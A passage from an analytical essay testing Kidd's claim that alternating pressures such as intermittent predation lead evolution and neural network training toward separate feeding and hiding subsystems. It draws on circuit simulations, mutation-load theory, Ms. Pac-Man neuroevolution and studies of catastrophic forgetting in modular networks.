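Simulated logic circuits are closer to Kidd's problem because a population can get stuck on a mediocre design. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) measured how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal, then divided the time under a fixed goal by the time under changing goals to get the speed-up. For the hardest circuit goals, alternating between goals with shared sub-problems sped up evolution by a factor of about 95 (± 45).

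The speed-up was larger for harder goals. Across the circuit goals, it rose roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal took ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up was about five times as large, so it took about twice as long under changing goals.

In the comparison conditions, alternating the main goal with a new random goal each time still sped up evolution by a factor of about 45, give or take 20. Alternating it with periods without selection gave a factor of about 2.5, and alternating it repeatedly with the same random goal slowed evolution down. New random goals share no particular sub-problems with the main one, so much of the speed-up may come from escaping mediocre designs. Shared sub-problems seem to increase the speed-up further, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

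In their abstract, Kashtan and colleagues propose that changing goals also guide populations towards modular solutions that adapt easily. This guidance supports Kidd's argument, but escape from poor designs alone does not, because a population could equally leave a poor separate design for a better combined one.

Kashtan was thinking of animals as well as circuits. In *Switching Goals*, the Weizmann Institute of Science's account of the 2007 research, he gives the needs to eat, avoid being eaten and reproduce as examples of sub-goals. He explains that every environment requires all of them, but in different versions and combinations. His example is very close to Kidd's, except that the danger from predators is always present and changes only in form and importance.

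The guidance might consist of "trigger" positions in the genome, where a small mutation greatly changes one module and has little effect on the others. *Facilitated Variation* reports that, in other simulations, genomes acquire these positions when they evolve under modularly varying goals. The genomes in effect store information about past goals, which helps the population with a new goal only if that goal is related to the old ones. In an animal, a trigger might be a gene that sets how readily the animal freezes.

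ScienceAlert's *New Evidence Reveals Evolution Itself May Actually Be Evolving* describes a similar result in digital populations that switched repeatedly between environments. The populations settled on designs in which single mutations could reconfigure a pathway. That would make the next adaptation easier to reach, but a design without separate subsystems can also have a useful mutation nearby. Changing environments also don't always help. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) reports simulations in which the result depended strongly on which changing environment was chosen.

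### Whether small circuits are easier to find

In the section "Circuit complexity prior favors goal factorization" of *Selection processes for subagents*, Kidd gives another reason to expect separate parts. A small circuit constrains only a few of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free, so networks that contain it take up more of the space of possible parameter settings than networks that contain a large circuit. Kidd suspects that training is therefore more likely to find several small circuits, with an overseer to switch between them, than one large circuit that serves every goal.

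The conclusion depends on how large the combined circuit is. Suppose a circuit works only if each of its parameters falls within a particular tenth of its range. The working settings of a circuit with 10 parameters then make up 10⁻¹⁰ of its parameter space. For four such circuits together, one per goal, the fraction is 10⁻⁴⁰. For a combined circuit with 30 parameters, it is 10⁻³⁰, which is ten billion times as large, even though the combined circuit is three times the size of each small one.

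Kidd requires only that the combined circuit be "significantly larger than each small circuit", which is too weak. On this simple count, separate subsystems are easier to reach only if the combined circuit is larger than all the small circuits and the overseer put together. It could be that large if weighing every combination of food and danger needed many special adjustments. It would not be if feeding and hiding could share most of their machinery, such as the parts that recognise objects and plan movements.

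A fuller count would include every circuit that does the job. This raises the count for small circuits, because each can sit in many parts of a network. It also raises the count for tangled designs, because there are many ways to spread a calculation across the same connections. Kashtan and colleagues state that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones, and give this as one reason simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. Their statement concerns small systems under fixed goals, but it still counts against assuming that separate circuits generally fill more of the space. Volume also doesn't determine what a local search will reach, since poor designs may lie between the starting point and a large region of good ones.

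In a forum discussion of the AI Safety Camp team's project, one commenter reasoned that training several small networks should be easier than training one large network of the same total size, so a search might find a modular solution more easily if the task divides into parts. The reply was that the optimiser has only the total loss. If one module is excellent and another is terrible, the total loss is still bad, and the optimiser may change the excellent module without any sign that it was already right.

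The severity of this problem depends on how the parts combine. Suppose two modules produce the numbers A and B, which should both be 1. If the loss adds their separate squared errors, gradient descent leaves a correct A unchanged, however wrong B is. The modules interfere if the loss instead depends only on how far the product A × B is from 1. With A at 1 and B at 0.2, gradient descent increases B five times as fast as A, but it still pushes A above its correct value. The problem can be worse in the 2005 circuits. Under the AND goal, if the second comparison always gave 0, the output would be 0 whatever the first gave, so selection would not act to preserve the first.

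This is probably less of a problem for feeding and hiding. As a rough approximation, an animal's reproductive success is its chance of surviving multiplied by the number of offspring its food will support. A mutation that lets it feed 10% more offspring then raises its reproductive success by 10%, whether it hides well or badly. Selection acts only on overall reproductive success, but it still favours the right change to each part. This works less well when a mutation alters both at once, for example by making the animal feed longer in the open.

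Intermittent danger could help a local search reach separate subsystems. While predators are absent, reproductive success doesn't depend on hiding, so selection can improve feeding even in animals that hide badly. When predators return, animals with an established feeding circuit mainly need a better hiding circuit. This supports Kidd's emphasis on a second pressure that comes and goes, provided that predators return before accumulated mutations destroy the hiding circuit.

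### What the foraging case would need

For an animal, the 2009 model's result requires food and danger to vary independently often enough that mistakes from mixing them do more harm than separate connections do. This is plausible where predators roam widely, but less so where the richest feeding places are always the most dangerous, because the animal then rarely needs to distinguish the two. The conflict between feeding and hiding must also be simple enough for a few suppressing connections to resolve. If the right response to danger depends on how hungry the animal is and how much food is within reach, as it often does, the common solution will contain many more connections.

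Any further advantage from repeated genetic adaptation would depend on how often the danger changes. Evolution needs enough time between changes to adjust the hiding circuit, but not so much that the circuits merge.

Kidd's full claim also requires the combined circuit to be hard to reach, which researchers could test directly in simulation. They would evolve one population to feed well, then introduce intermittent predators and see which designs appear. They would start a second population with a good combined circuit built by hand. If that circuit survived and outperformed the separate subsystems, but the first population almost never evolved it, the difficulty of reaching it would explain the separation. If the hand-built circuit instead broke up into separate parts, selection would be favouring the separate design for some other reason.

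## Whether damage to one subsystem is less harmful than damage to a shared one

Kidd also claims in *Selection processes for subagents* that a mutation does less harm if it damages only hiding or only feeding than if it damages both. The strongest version of the argument is that harmful mutations keep arising, so selection should preserve separate subsystems even if a shared one works just as well when intact.

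### Earlier versions of the argument

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when a call comes. Simon assumed a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, and calculated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. That calculation contains a mistake, and Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, puts the correct figure at about 1,973. Tempus needs 2.3 million steps on average, and Hora needs 1,174.

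The parable is about assembling a watch, though, while Kidd's claim is about damage to a finished animal. A broken gear can stop a running watch whichever watchmaker built it. Simon's lesson for evolution was that complex forms appear much sooner if the simpler intermediate forms are stable. That bears more on whether a search can reach separate subsystems than on whether separation makes damage less harmful.

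*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) makes an argument closer to Kidd's. It quotes the biologist John Bonner, who suggested in 1988 that organisms group the actions of their genes into "gene nets", and that a change confined to one net is more likely to leave a viable organism. *A genome-wide test of the modular structure of pleiotropy* (Collet, McGuigan and colleagues, 2016) lists the same benefit among the reasons biologists expect modularity to help organisms evolve.

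But Wagner and Altenberg doubt that such protection creates modules. If an animal is already well adapted and mutations only make it worse, selection favours keeping every trait as it is. They expect this selection to weaken the effects of all mutations, whether they affect one function or several. Mutations would then harm the animal less, but feeding and hiding would not become more separate.

### Comparing one flaw with two

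Suppose a mutation cuts each function it affects by 10%, and fitness is the product of the two functions. If the mutation damages a separate hiding subsystem, the animal's fitness is 0.90. If it damages shared machinery, the animal's fitness is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so Kidd is right that damage to the shared machinery is worse for that animal.

However, two separate subsystems may need twice as many genes as one shared system, and would then have twice as many mutations. For every animal with a flaw in the shared design, there would be two with a flaw in the separate design. Those two would have a combined fitness of 1.80, compared with 1.81 for one flawed and one intact animal with the shared design. The average damage from new mutations would be almost the same, and separation would reduce it only if the separate subsystems needed fewer than 1.9 times as many genes as the shared one.

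Separation passes this test if feeding and hiding need different mechanisms, as Kidd supposes, but not if they could use nearly all the same ones.

The illustration may also understate the harm from shared flaws. Jones's *On the origin of complexity* describes an analysis of mutations in yeast, nematode worms and mice that found that genes affecting more traits also tend to affect each trait more strongly. If a shared flaw cut each function by 15% instead of 10%, fitness would fall to 0.72, and separation would be better even with twice as many genes. But the analysis compared genes within the same organisms, and nobody knows how much worse each flaw would be if feeding and hiding shared a circuit.

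Separate subsystems do not protect an animal if losing either function is fatal. When predators are always present, an animal that feeds perfectly but cannot hide at all has a fitness of zero (1 × 0), the same as an animal that can do neither (0 × 0). Extra genes only add places where a fatal mutation can occur. Intermittent predation delays the deaths of animals that cannot hide, but their descendants still die when predators return unless another mutation has restored the ability. Kidd's argument therefore works best for flaws that impair a function without destroying it.

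### Why severity matters less in the long run

Even when flaws are milder, an advantage to the individual may not benefit the population. The mutation load is the loss of average fitness caused by recurring harmful mutations. *Caution, Overload* (Teicher, 2018) recounts how the geneticist Bruce Wallace traced the idea to J. B. S. Haldane's 1937 paper, *The Effect of Variation on Fitness*. Haldane found that the load depends on how often harmful mutations arise and hardly at all on how harmful each one is.

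The derivation is short for a large asexual population, as in *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast*. Let p be the proportion of animals with no harmful mutations, and give them a fitness of 1. Let W be the average fitness of the population and u the chance that a newborn acquires a harmful mutation. Selection multiplies the proportion of unmutated animals by 1/W, and mutation then reduces it by the factor 1 − u:

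next generation's p = p × (1 − u) / W

In the long run p settles at a constant value, so W must equal 1 − u, which does not depend on how severe the mutations are.

A flaw's severity has little effect on the population's total loss of fitness, because selection removes milder flaws more slowly, so more animals carry them. Suppose that two flaws each arise in one newborn in 10,000. A flaw that reduces fitness by 10% lasts for about ten generations, so at any time about ten animals in 10,000 carry it. A flaw that reduces fitness by 19% lasts for about five generations, so about five carry it. Ten animals losing 10% each and five losing 19% each both add up to roughly the fitness of one animal per 10,000.

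A lecture from the University of Utah shows the same cancellation in animals with two copies of each gene. If the effects of different mutations multiply, average fitness is about e^(−U), where U is the average number of new harmful mutations in each newborn. A shared system with a U of 0.01 would have a load of about 1%. Separate subsystems with twice as many genes would have a U of 0.02 and a load of about 2%. With the same number of genes, they would have the same load as the shared system. Either way, confining the damage, the advantage that Kidd described, does not reduce the long-run load.

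This result holds only if the population is so large that chance does not matter and has reached a balance between mutation and selection. The mutation rate must also be constant, reverse mutations must be negligible, and each flaw must affect fitness independently of the others.

The assumptions look doubtful for animals like us. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies the formula to an estimate of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person. If selection acted on survival, 89% of offspring would die without reproducing, and each woman would need about 18 children to maintain the population. People do not have that many children, so something else must limit the damage. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* argues that calculations that ignore severity are unrealistic for humans, although they may suit many microbes. Haldane's result is still a useful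 baseline for Kidd's argument. Anyone who expects confined damage to benefit a population has to identify which assumption fails and show that the failure favours separation.

### Designs that make some mutations harmless

One way to lower the load is to reduce the number of harmful mutations. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, prove that a modular design can do this under certain conditions. They compare two ways of connecting three decision-making modules. In the unitary design, all three are directly connected, and any mutation affects the animal's action. In the modular design, two advisory modules each recommend an action independently, and the third chooses the recommendation closer to its own stored response.

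If a mutation damages one of the two advisers in the modular design, the third module can still use the other, so the mutation may have no effect. In a stable environment, a population with this design grows faster in the long run than one with the unitary design, even if both use the same amount of energy. This is compatible with Haldane's result, which counts only harmful mutations.

The proof doesn't fit Kidd's animal well. In the proof, both advisers work on the same decision and either can replace the other, but a feeding subsystem can't replace a broken hiding subsystem. Two hiding subsystems would provide that backup, but the argument would then support spare copies of each function instead of separate specialists. Bisin and Iantchev also assume that every mutation in the unitary design is harmful, but real networks with many connections between their parts can tolerate some mutations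 without changing behaviour.

The modular design has a weaker advantage in their model when the environment fluctuates. They assume that the unitary design responds more precisely to changes but uses more energy. The modular design is then sure to outcompete the unitary one only if its precision exceeds a critical level. An animal that has to judge exactly how much danger to accept for a meal might need more precision than two loosely connected subsystems can provide.

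### A hiding subsystem that selection rarely tests

Suppose predators appear in one generation in ten. A flaw that reduces hiding by 10% then lowers its carriers' fitness by about 1% per generation on average. A flaw in shared machinery lowers it by about 11%, because it also reduces feeding in every generation. Separation therefore makes the average flaw in hiding much less harmful, which seems to strengthen Kidd's case, but selection is correspondingly slow to remove the flaw.

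Suppose that the average newborn acquires 0.01 new flaws in its hiding genes, each of which cuts hiding by 10%. Ten generations add 0.1 flaws per animal, while each visit by predators removes about a tenth of the accumulated flaws. The two balance when the average animal carries one flaw as the predators arrive, and the population loses nearly 10% of its fitness in that generation. Shared machinery with the same mutation rate would carry only about 0.1 flaws per animal, because selection acts on it in every generation. That population would lose about 2% of its fitness when predators visit.

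Averaged over the whole cycle, the loss is about 1% per generation in both cases, and flaws in a separate feeding subsystem would add to it. This agrees with *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*, which generalises the classical result to selection that varies over time. But in the separate design, the loss from flaws in the hiding subsystem is concentrated in the generations when the animals most need to hide.

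Longer absences are worse. After 1,000 generations without predators, the average animal would have acquired ten new flaws, and the population would hide only a little more than a third as well as before. Chance also becomes important, especially in small populations. As *Drift-diffusion threshold* explains, selection cannot act on a fitness difference much smaller than the random variation in how many offspring animals leave. The threshold is roughly one divided by the population size. If predators came in one generation in 1,000, a 10% flaw in hiding would reduce fitness by about 0.01% on average, and in a population of 1,000 its spread would depend mostly on chance. A flaw in a shared subsystem would still reduce fitness by about 10%, so selection would keep removing it.

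Biologists call this weakening of a pressure "relaxed selection". The behavioural ecologist Daniel Blumstein proposed in 2006 that defences can survive it. Most prey have several predators, and according to his multipredator hypothesis, defences against different predators evolve together as a package. A single remaining predator may then be enough to preserve defences against others that have disappeared. If the hypothesis is right, a hiding subsystem that deals with many kinds of danger will last longer, because it affects the animal's survival more often. Dividing it into a separate circuit for each predator would remove that protection.

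The evidence from islands is mixed. In 2005, Blumstein and Janice Daniel compared kangaroos and wallabies on islands with those on the mainland. The island animals fed more, were less vigilant, and tended to lose the habit of relaxing their guard in larger groups. But mainland animals were no quicker to flee, and the researchers found no evidence that the absence of all predators itself caused the differences. Isolation can change a population in other ways, for instance if its few founders were unusual. The comparison shows that some antipredator behaviour can fade, but it did not examine whether feeding and defence shared any mechanisms, so it does not show that separation makes the behaviour fade faster.

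Selection can also remove a little-used subsystem because it uses resources, even before mutations degrade it. Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost their modularity in this way once the goal stopped changing. *Facilitated Variation*, by Parter, Kashtan and Alon, reports that similar circuits also lost their tendency to produce useful new variants. The preference for small circuits in that test was not especially weak, since each gate beyond the tenth reduced fitness by 0.2, on a scale where a perfect circuit scored 1. An animal's hiding circuits also use energy while predators are away, so both selection and mutation could degrade them.

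### Helpful mutations

Separation may matter more for mutations that improve an animal than for those that harm it. Wagner and Altenberg argue that complex adaptations can accumulate only if an improvement in one part usually leaves earlier improvements in other parts intact.

The geneticist R. A. Fisher proposed a model that allows us to put numbers on this. It treats an animal with n independent traits as a point in a space with n dimensions. The best possible animal is another point, at a distance d, and a mutation moves the animal a distance r in a random direction. The mutation helps if it brings the animal closer to the best point. When n is large, the proportion of mutations that help is approximately

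1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. If r is a fifth of d, about 31% of mutations help an animal with 25 traits, 16% help one with 100, and only 2% help one with 400. With more traits, a random change is more likely to spoil something.

*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) describes how H. Allen Orr combined this model with the genetics of how mutations spread in *Adaptation and the cost of complexity* (2000). Orr found that in complex animals, a helpful mutation also brings a smaller gain and is less likely to spread through the population. The gain and the chance of spreading each fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n.

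Welch and Waxman (2003) concluded in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* that adding modules to the model, so that each mutation affects fewer traits, reduces this cost only to a limited extent. They tested several other changes to the model and reached the same conclusion. They also noted that there was little evidence about whether the cost applies in nature.

Fisher's model suggests why modules help less than expected. Suppose the animal's 100 traits are divided equally between feeding and hiding, and each mutation affects only one group, while the number and overall size of the mutations stay the same. If both groups are equally far from their best values, 16% of mutations are still helpful and adaptation is no faster. Each mutation disturbs half as many traits, but it can also correct only half of what is wrong with the animal.

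The result is different if feeding is already perfect and only hiding needs to change, as when Kidd's animal faces a new predator but its food stays the same. About 24% of the mutations in the hiding group then help, but none in the feeding group do, so the overall proportion falls to 12%. However, the helpful mutations bring larger gains and are more likely to spread, and adaptation is about 1.9 times as fast as with the shared design.

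Wagner and Altenberg suggest that modules could first arise when selection changes some traits while holding others steady, but the process may be slow. In a simulation with 100 genes, selection pushed one trait in a new direction while holding another constant. The genes' capacity to vary the first trait kept rising for about 4,000 generations, far more slowly than the trait itself changed. Wagner and Altenberg also warn that selection for faster adaptation works poorly in sexual populations. A gene that makes helpful mutations more likely elsewhere in the genome can spread along with those mutations, but sexual reproduction soon separates them.

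Hansen (2003), in *Is modularity necessary for evolvability?*, raised the more basic objection that separation prevents interference but also reduces the number of genes that can alter each trait. If 100 genes can all affect hiding, selection has twice as many sources of variation in hiding as it would if 50 of them affected only feeding. According to *Biological Evolvability*, Hansen thinks this extra variation can outweigh the interference. Some shared mutations may also help both functions. Sharper eyesight, for example, would help an animal find food and notice predators.

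Data from yeast, worms and mice partly support both sides. The abstract quoted in *The adaptive space of complexity* reports that most genes affect few traits and that their effects are highly modular. It also suggests that pleiotropy has promoted the evolution of complexity, because the stronger effects of highly pleiotropic genes can make up for the lower chance that a mutation helps. Other researchers' data indicate much more pleiotropy, so the typical number of traits per gene is still in dispute.

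Parter, Kashtan and Alon measured harmful and helpful effects in the same simulated organisms. They evolved one set of logic circuits under a fixed goal and another under goals that changed one sub-problem at a time. They then mutated the circuits and recorded how far the outputs of the gates in each module changed. The typical effect of a mutation on other modules was 0.01 with varying goals and 0.04 with a fixed goal. The effect on the module containing the mutation was slightly larger with varying goals, at 0.14 compared with 0.12. In simulated RNA molecules, varying goals also increased the effect within a module but did not significantly reduce the effect on other modules.

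Varying goals confined the damage in the circuits, but the organisms that evolved under a fixed goal withstood mutations better. A population with a fixed goal tends to settle on designs that still work the same way after most single mutations. Varying goals keep a population close to designs that suit other goals, so more mutations change what the organism does. This matters for Kidd's argument because damage can be confined to one subsystem without being reduced.

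This closeness to other designs also made mutations more useful when the goal changed. In one test, the researchers mixed equal numbers of the two kinds of circuit and gave them a goal with one new sub-problem and the rest familiar. Descendants of the circuits evolved under varying goals took over in about 70% of the runs, which supports the idea that separate subsystems would help a population adapt to a new kind of predator. When the new goal was random, the two kinds were equally likely to win. RNA molecules with a history of varying goals showed no clear advantage on new sub-problems, but they won about 68% of the runs when familiar sub-problems appeared in a new combination. These results held with and without recombination, which makes them more relevant to animals that reproduce sexually than Wagner and Altenberg's warning might suggest.

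## Whether the effect carries over to trained networks and agents

Kidd means his argument to cover training as well as evolution, but most of the experiments so far used populations that mutate and reproduce. Gradient descent usually works on a single network, so when the objective changes, the same network that learned to feed has to learn to hide. It could develop a hiding subsystem beside its feeding circuit, as Kidd expects, or training could alter the feeding circuit's connections until the network can hide but no longer feed.

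### How a new skill overwrites an old one

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) explain that a learning algorithm changes any connection that helps with the current problem, including those that encode older skills. Animals also forget as they learn, but more gradually.

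A network with two connections is enough to show the effect. Suppose it decides whether to approach something from a sweet smell and a rustling sound:

approach = w₁ × (smell) + w₂ × (rustle)

A positive result means approach and a negative one means retreat. Fruit in a bush smells sweet and rustles, so the input (1, 1) should produce 1. A snake only rustles, so (0, 1) should produce −1. If both weights start at 0, training on fruit raises them equally, to (½, ½). Training on snakes then changes only w₂, because snakes have no sweet smell, and the weights end at (½, −1). The network now retreats from snakes, but it also retreats from fruit, because its response to fruit is ½ − 1 = −½.

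The weights (2, −1) would give the right response to both fruit and snakes. If training keeps alternating between the two, the error on fruit after each round of snakes falls from 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.375, and the weights gradually approach (2, −1). Mixing the two kinds of example leads to the same weights without the swings, which is why programmers normally shuffle their training data. Very fast alternation has the same effect, as in the 2009 matrix model. Ellefsen and colleagues object that mixing examples is unrealistic for animals and robots, which do not meet all their problems at once.

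Neither schedule produces separate subsystems in this example, since w₂ affects the response to both fruit and snakes. Forgetting makes separate subsystems useful, but gradient descent won't necessarily build them. Gradient descent reduces the present error, and protecting the fruit skill from later training doesn't lower the error during the fruit stage. Evolution can favour a design that protects the skill, because animals that forget how to feed leave fewer offspring.

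### Ghosts that are sometimes prey

In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pills in a maze while four ghosts hunt her. Eating one of the few power pills briefly reverses the roles and lets her eat the ghosts. The game therefore has food that is always worth eating and predators that are dangerous only some of the time, with the complication that the predators become food.

In *Evolving Multimodal Behavior With Modular Neural Networks in Ms. Pac-Man* (2014), Schrum and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man. Some of the networks had several output modules, each able to steer Ms. Pac-Man by itself. Each module also had a "preference neuron", and the module with the strongest preference took control at that moment. Evolution determined what each module did and when it was in control. The modules could share inputs and internal neurons, so they were not necessarily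 completely separate.

In *Solving Multiple Isolated, Interleaved, and Blended Tasks through Modular Neuroevolution*, Schrum and Miikkulainen compared the obvious division, one module for dangerous ghosts and one for edible ghosts, with divisions that evolved on their own. They ran each design 30 times for 200 generations. In the standard game, an eaten ghost soon returns as a threat, sometimes while others are still edible. Networks that had to use one module whenever any ghost was edible, and another at all other times, did not score significantly higher than networks with a single module.

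Some of the free networks evolved roughly the same division anyway. In these networks, which scored between 8,000 and 15,000, the module for threats was in control about 75% of the time. The best networks, which scored between 16,000 and 20,000, used one module more than 95% of the time, for eating pills, avoiding ghosts and chasing edible ones. The other module took over when ghosts had nearly surrounded Ms. Pac-Man. This let her wait at a junction for the ghosts to come close, then use the escape module to lead them to a power pill, after which they were easy to catch.

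Evolution therefore separated only the emergency response and kept ordinary caution with feeding, so the division was not between food and danger. An animal organised this way would resemble the zebrafish larvae described earlier, if they do have an independent escape circuit for unmistakable predators.

Schrum and Miikkulainen suggest how one module could both flee and chase. The networks had a sensor that counted the safe junctions ahead, based on whether a dangerous ghost could reach them first. Suppose a module is mildly attracted to all ghosts but more strongly attracted to safe routes. When the ghosts are dangerous, the stronger attraction makes Ms. Pac-Man flee. When they are edible, they no longer make a route unsafe, so the weaker attraction makes her chase them. Because the same connections could produce both behaviours, a second module for chasing would add little.

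The results also depended on how cleanly the game separated the roles. In an "interleaved" version, ghosts that had been eaten stayed locked up until the edible period ended, so the free ghosts were either all dangerous or all edible. In this version, the human division scored far higher than a single module, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the evolved divisions. But the best individual scores, from 20,000 to 26,000, again came from networks with an escape module. In an "isolated" version, networks played the pill-eating and ghost-eating parts as separate games. Networks with several modules improved faster at first, but by the end no design was reliably better than another. This may be partly because the ghost-eating part was easy, which left little room for the scores to differ.

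Separate senses can also reduce the need for separate modules. Schrum (2014), in *Evolving Multimodal Behavior Through Modular Multiobjective Neuroevolution*, evolved players for the interleaved game with each of two sets of sensors. The first set gave the distance to each ghost, dangerous or edible, and a single signal for whether the ghosts were edible. Only networks with several modules used this information well. The second set had separate sensors for dangerous and edible ghosts, and single-module networks using it did about as well as the others. So an animal that smells its food and sees its predators may have less need for separate internal circuits than one that has to tell them apart with the same sense.

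The 2014 experiments also contain some of the best evidence for Kidd's claim about reachability. Most single-module networks scored below 11,000, but five of the 20 runs produced much better ones. When Schrum and Miikkulainen retested the champions with extra lives, the best single-module network averaged 32,009 points, compared with 32,959 for the best network with two modules. A good combined design was therefore possible, but evolution seldom produced it. The experimenters did, however, help the separate design evolve by supplying the module slots and the means of arbitration, both of which Kidd's animal would have to evolve. The ghosts also changed roles in every version, so the experiments did not test whether predators that were always dangerous would have led to the same modules.

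### Learning new foods every season

Ellefsen and colleagues combined evolution with learning, so that forgetting could affect fitness. Each simulated animal lived for three years, and each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Each season had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the animal encountered each of them once a day. The experimenters changed which foods were poisonous for each new lifetime, so evolution could not build the answers into the network. When summer returned, its foods were the same as before, so an animal that remembered them could avoid the poisons at once.

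The networks contained neurons that could turn learning up or down in particular connections, which is called neuromodulation. Selection favoured performance alone in one condition, and both performance and fewer connections in the other. Each condition had 100 runs of 20,000 generations.

| | No connection cost | Connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (0.5 for eating everything or nothing, 1 for perfect) | 0.78 | 0.94 |
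| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Runs with a separate learning module | 4% | 31% |
| Performance when forced to forget each season | 0.91 | 0.91 |

All values except the percentages are medians. The last row comes from a control in which, at every change of season, the experimenters erased what the animals had learned. This removed the advantage of the connection cost, as expected if the cost helps mainly by protecting memories. It also made the networks without a connection cost perform better than they had with their memories intact, evidently because what they had learned in summer was interfering with what they learned in winter.

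Both conditions had changing seasons, so changing seasons alone did not solve this problem. This is some evidence against the idea that alternation is enough to separate skills, but the experiment had no condition with a constant season, so it cannot show whether alternation raised modularity.

The separate learning module served both summer and winter, so the networks had not split into one subsystem for each season. The module contained the signals for reward and punishment and most or all of the neurons that regulated learning. The experimenters had given each season's foods their own inputs, which would have made it easier to keep the two sets of memories apart. An animal whose summer and winter foods looked alike would face a harder problem.

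The benefit of modularity is also hard to separate from that of having fewer connections. Both went with better performance, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that sparseness itself might reduce forgetting. Modular wiring is also not sufficient, because keeping skills in different places is of little use if the network cannot stop learning in one place while it learns in another. When they removed neuromodulation, which makes this possible, the networks with a connection cost had a higher Q, 0.33, but their performance was only 0.72.

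### One learner for each need

An engineer can build separate subsystems into an agent, which avoids the question of how they arise. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, did this for agents that had to keep several internal quantities at healthy levels, much as an animal regulates its energy and temperature. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which actions to take. Their modular agents had a separate learner for each need, and the learners competed to control the agent's actions. A standard agent had a single learner, trained to maximise one overall measure of how well the agent balanced its needs.

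The modular agents kept their internal quantities in balance much better, whether or not the environment changed. A likely advantage of this design is that the learners do not need a shared weighting of the needs. If an agent stores separate estimates of the food and the danger in each place, it can respond to hunger by giving more weight to the food estimate. An agent that stores only a combined score for each place has to learn new scores when it becomes hungry, unless hunger is also an input to its network.

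But separate learners can mislead an agent if each estimates the value of actions as though it will stay in control. Suppose a feeding learner gives a high value to walking towards fruit on the far side of a clearing, but the danger learner always takes control halfway across and turns the agent back. The agent keeps setting out because the feeding learner still values the journey as though the agent will get there. To avoid this, the feeding learner has to estimate what will happen when the whole agent acts, including the interruptions. Its estimates then depend on the danger learner's behaviour, so the two learners are less independent than they first seemed.

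Engineers also use separate learners to reduce forgetting. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep several policies, or several estimates of future reward, and activate or weight them as needed. Such an agent can adapt to new information while preserving some of what it learned earlier. This shows that separation can be useful in a trained agent, but it is weak evidence for Kidd's argument, which requires training to produce the separation, because here the designers built it in.

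### When the order of training can create modules

For training to divide skills between modules by itself, it has to send each task to a different module before the tasks overwrite each other. A small model shows when this can happen. Let two modules consist of one weight each, and let each have a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much it contributes:

output = (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂) × (input)

For an input of 1, task A requires an output of 1 and task B requires −1. The input doesn't show which task is current. The weights start at 0.2 and −0.2, and both gates start half open.

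If training adjusts the gates much faster than the weights, then during a long stretch of task A the first gate opens and the second closes almost at once, because this brings the output closer to 1. The first weight then rises to 1, while the second barely changes because its gate is shut. When task B begins, the gates swap, and the second weight falls to −1. When task A returns, the network only has to swap its gates again, because the first weight still has the value it learned for task A.

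If the gates hardly move, both tasks use both weights. Training on task A raises the weights to 1.2 and 0.8, and training on task B then lowers them to −0.8 and −1.2. Training on each task overwrites what the network learned from the other, even though a spare module was available.

If training instead mixes the tasks at random, no setting of the gates is right for both, and the network does best by outputting 0. Long blocks of one task therefore provide the information that a cue would. The gates could learn to follow a cue even in mixed training, but a network could also use the cue without separate modules.

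Of the mechanisms considered so far, this one comes closest to the result Kidd expects, with one module per task and a switch between them. His requirement that one pressure comes and goes makes sense here, provided the pressure stays away long enough for the gates to settle. A trained network also preserves unused circuits better than an animal's lineage does. Mutations keep damaging a hiding circuit that selection no longer tests, but gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the current error. The weight would still shrink if the programmer also penalised large weights throughout training.

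However, the model makes the outcome easy because it starts with two modules, gates to choose between them, and weights that already lean in opposite directions. If both weights had started at 0.2, both gates would have opened for task A and both modules would have learned it.

In practice, training often fails to divide the work among modules, even when the network starts with modules and gates. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, gave networks tasks made up of several known rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a label for the rule, and each rule combined the numbers with its own pair of weights. The examples arrived in a random mixture. There were as many modules as rules, so each module could have specialized in a different rule.

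Networks often failed to learn the division through ordinary training. Sometimes one module was never active and another handled two rules, a failure that Mittal and colleagues call collapse. The gates could also respond to the numbers instead of the label, the only input they needed. On average, the modular networks only slightly outperformed a single large network. Networks did better when the experimenters set the gates so that each module received exactly one rule.

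This counts against a general bias towards modules in gradient descent. The trained gates could have copied the ones that the experimenters set, so a better design with separate modules existed, but training did not reach it. Kidd, by contrast, expects the combined design to be hard to reach. Specialisation also had a large benefit only when a task contained many rules. An animal that only has to feed and hide is closer to a task with few rules, where specialisation made little difference. But Mittal and colleagues trained on mixed examples throughout, so their results don't show whether long blocks would have helped.

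### Alternating sums of digits

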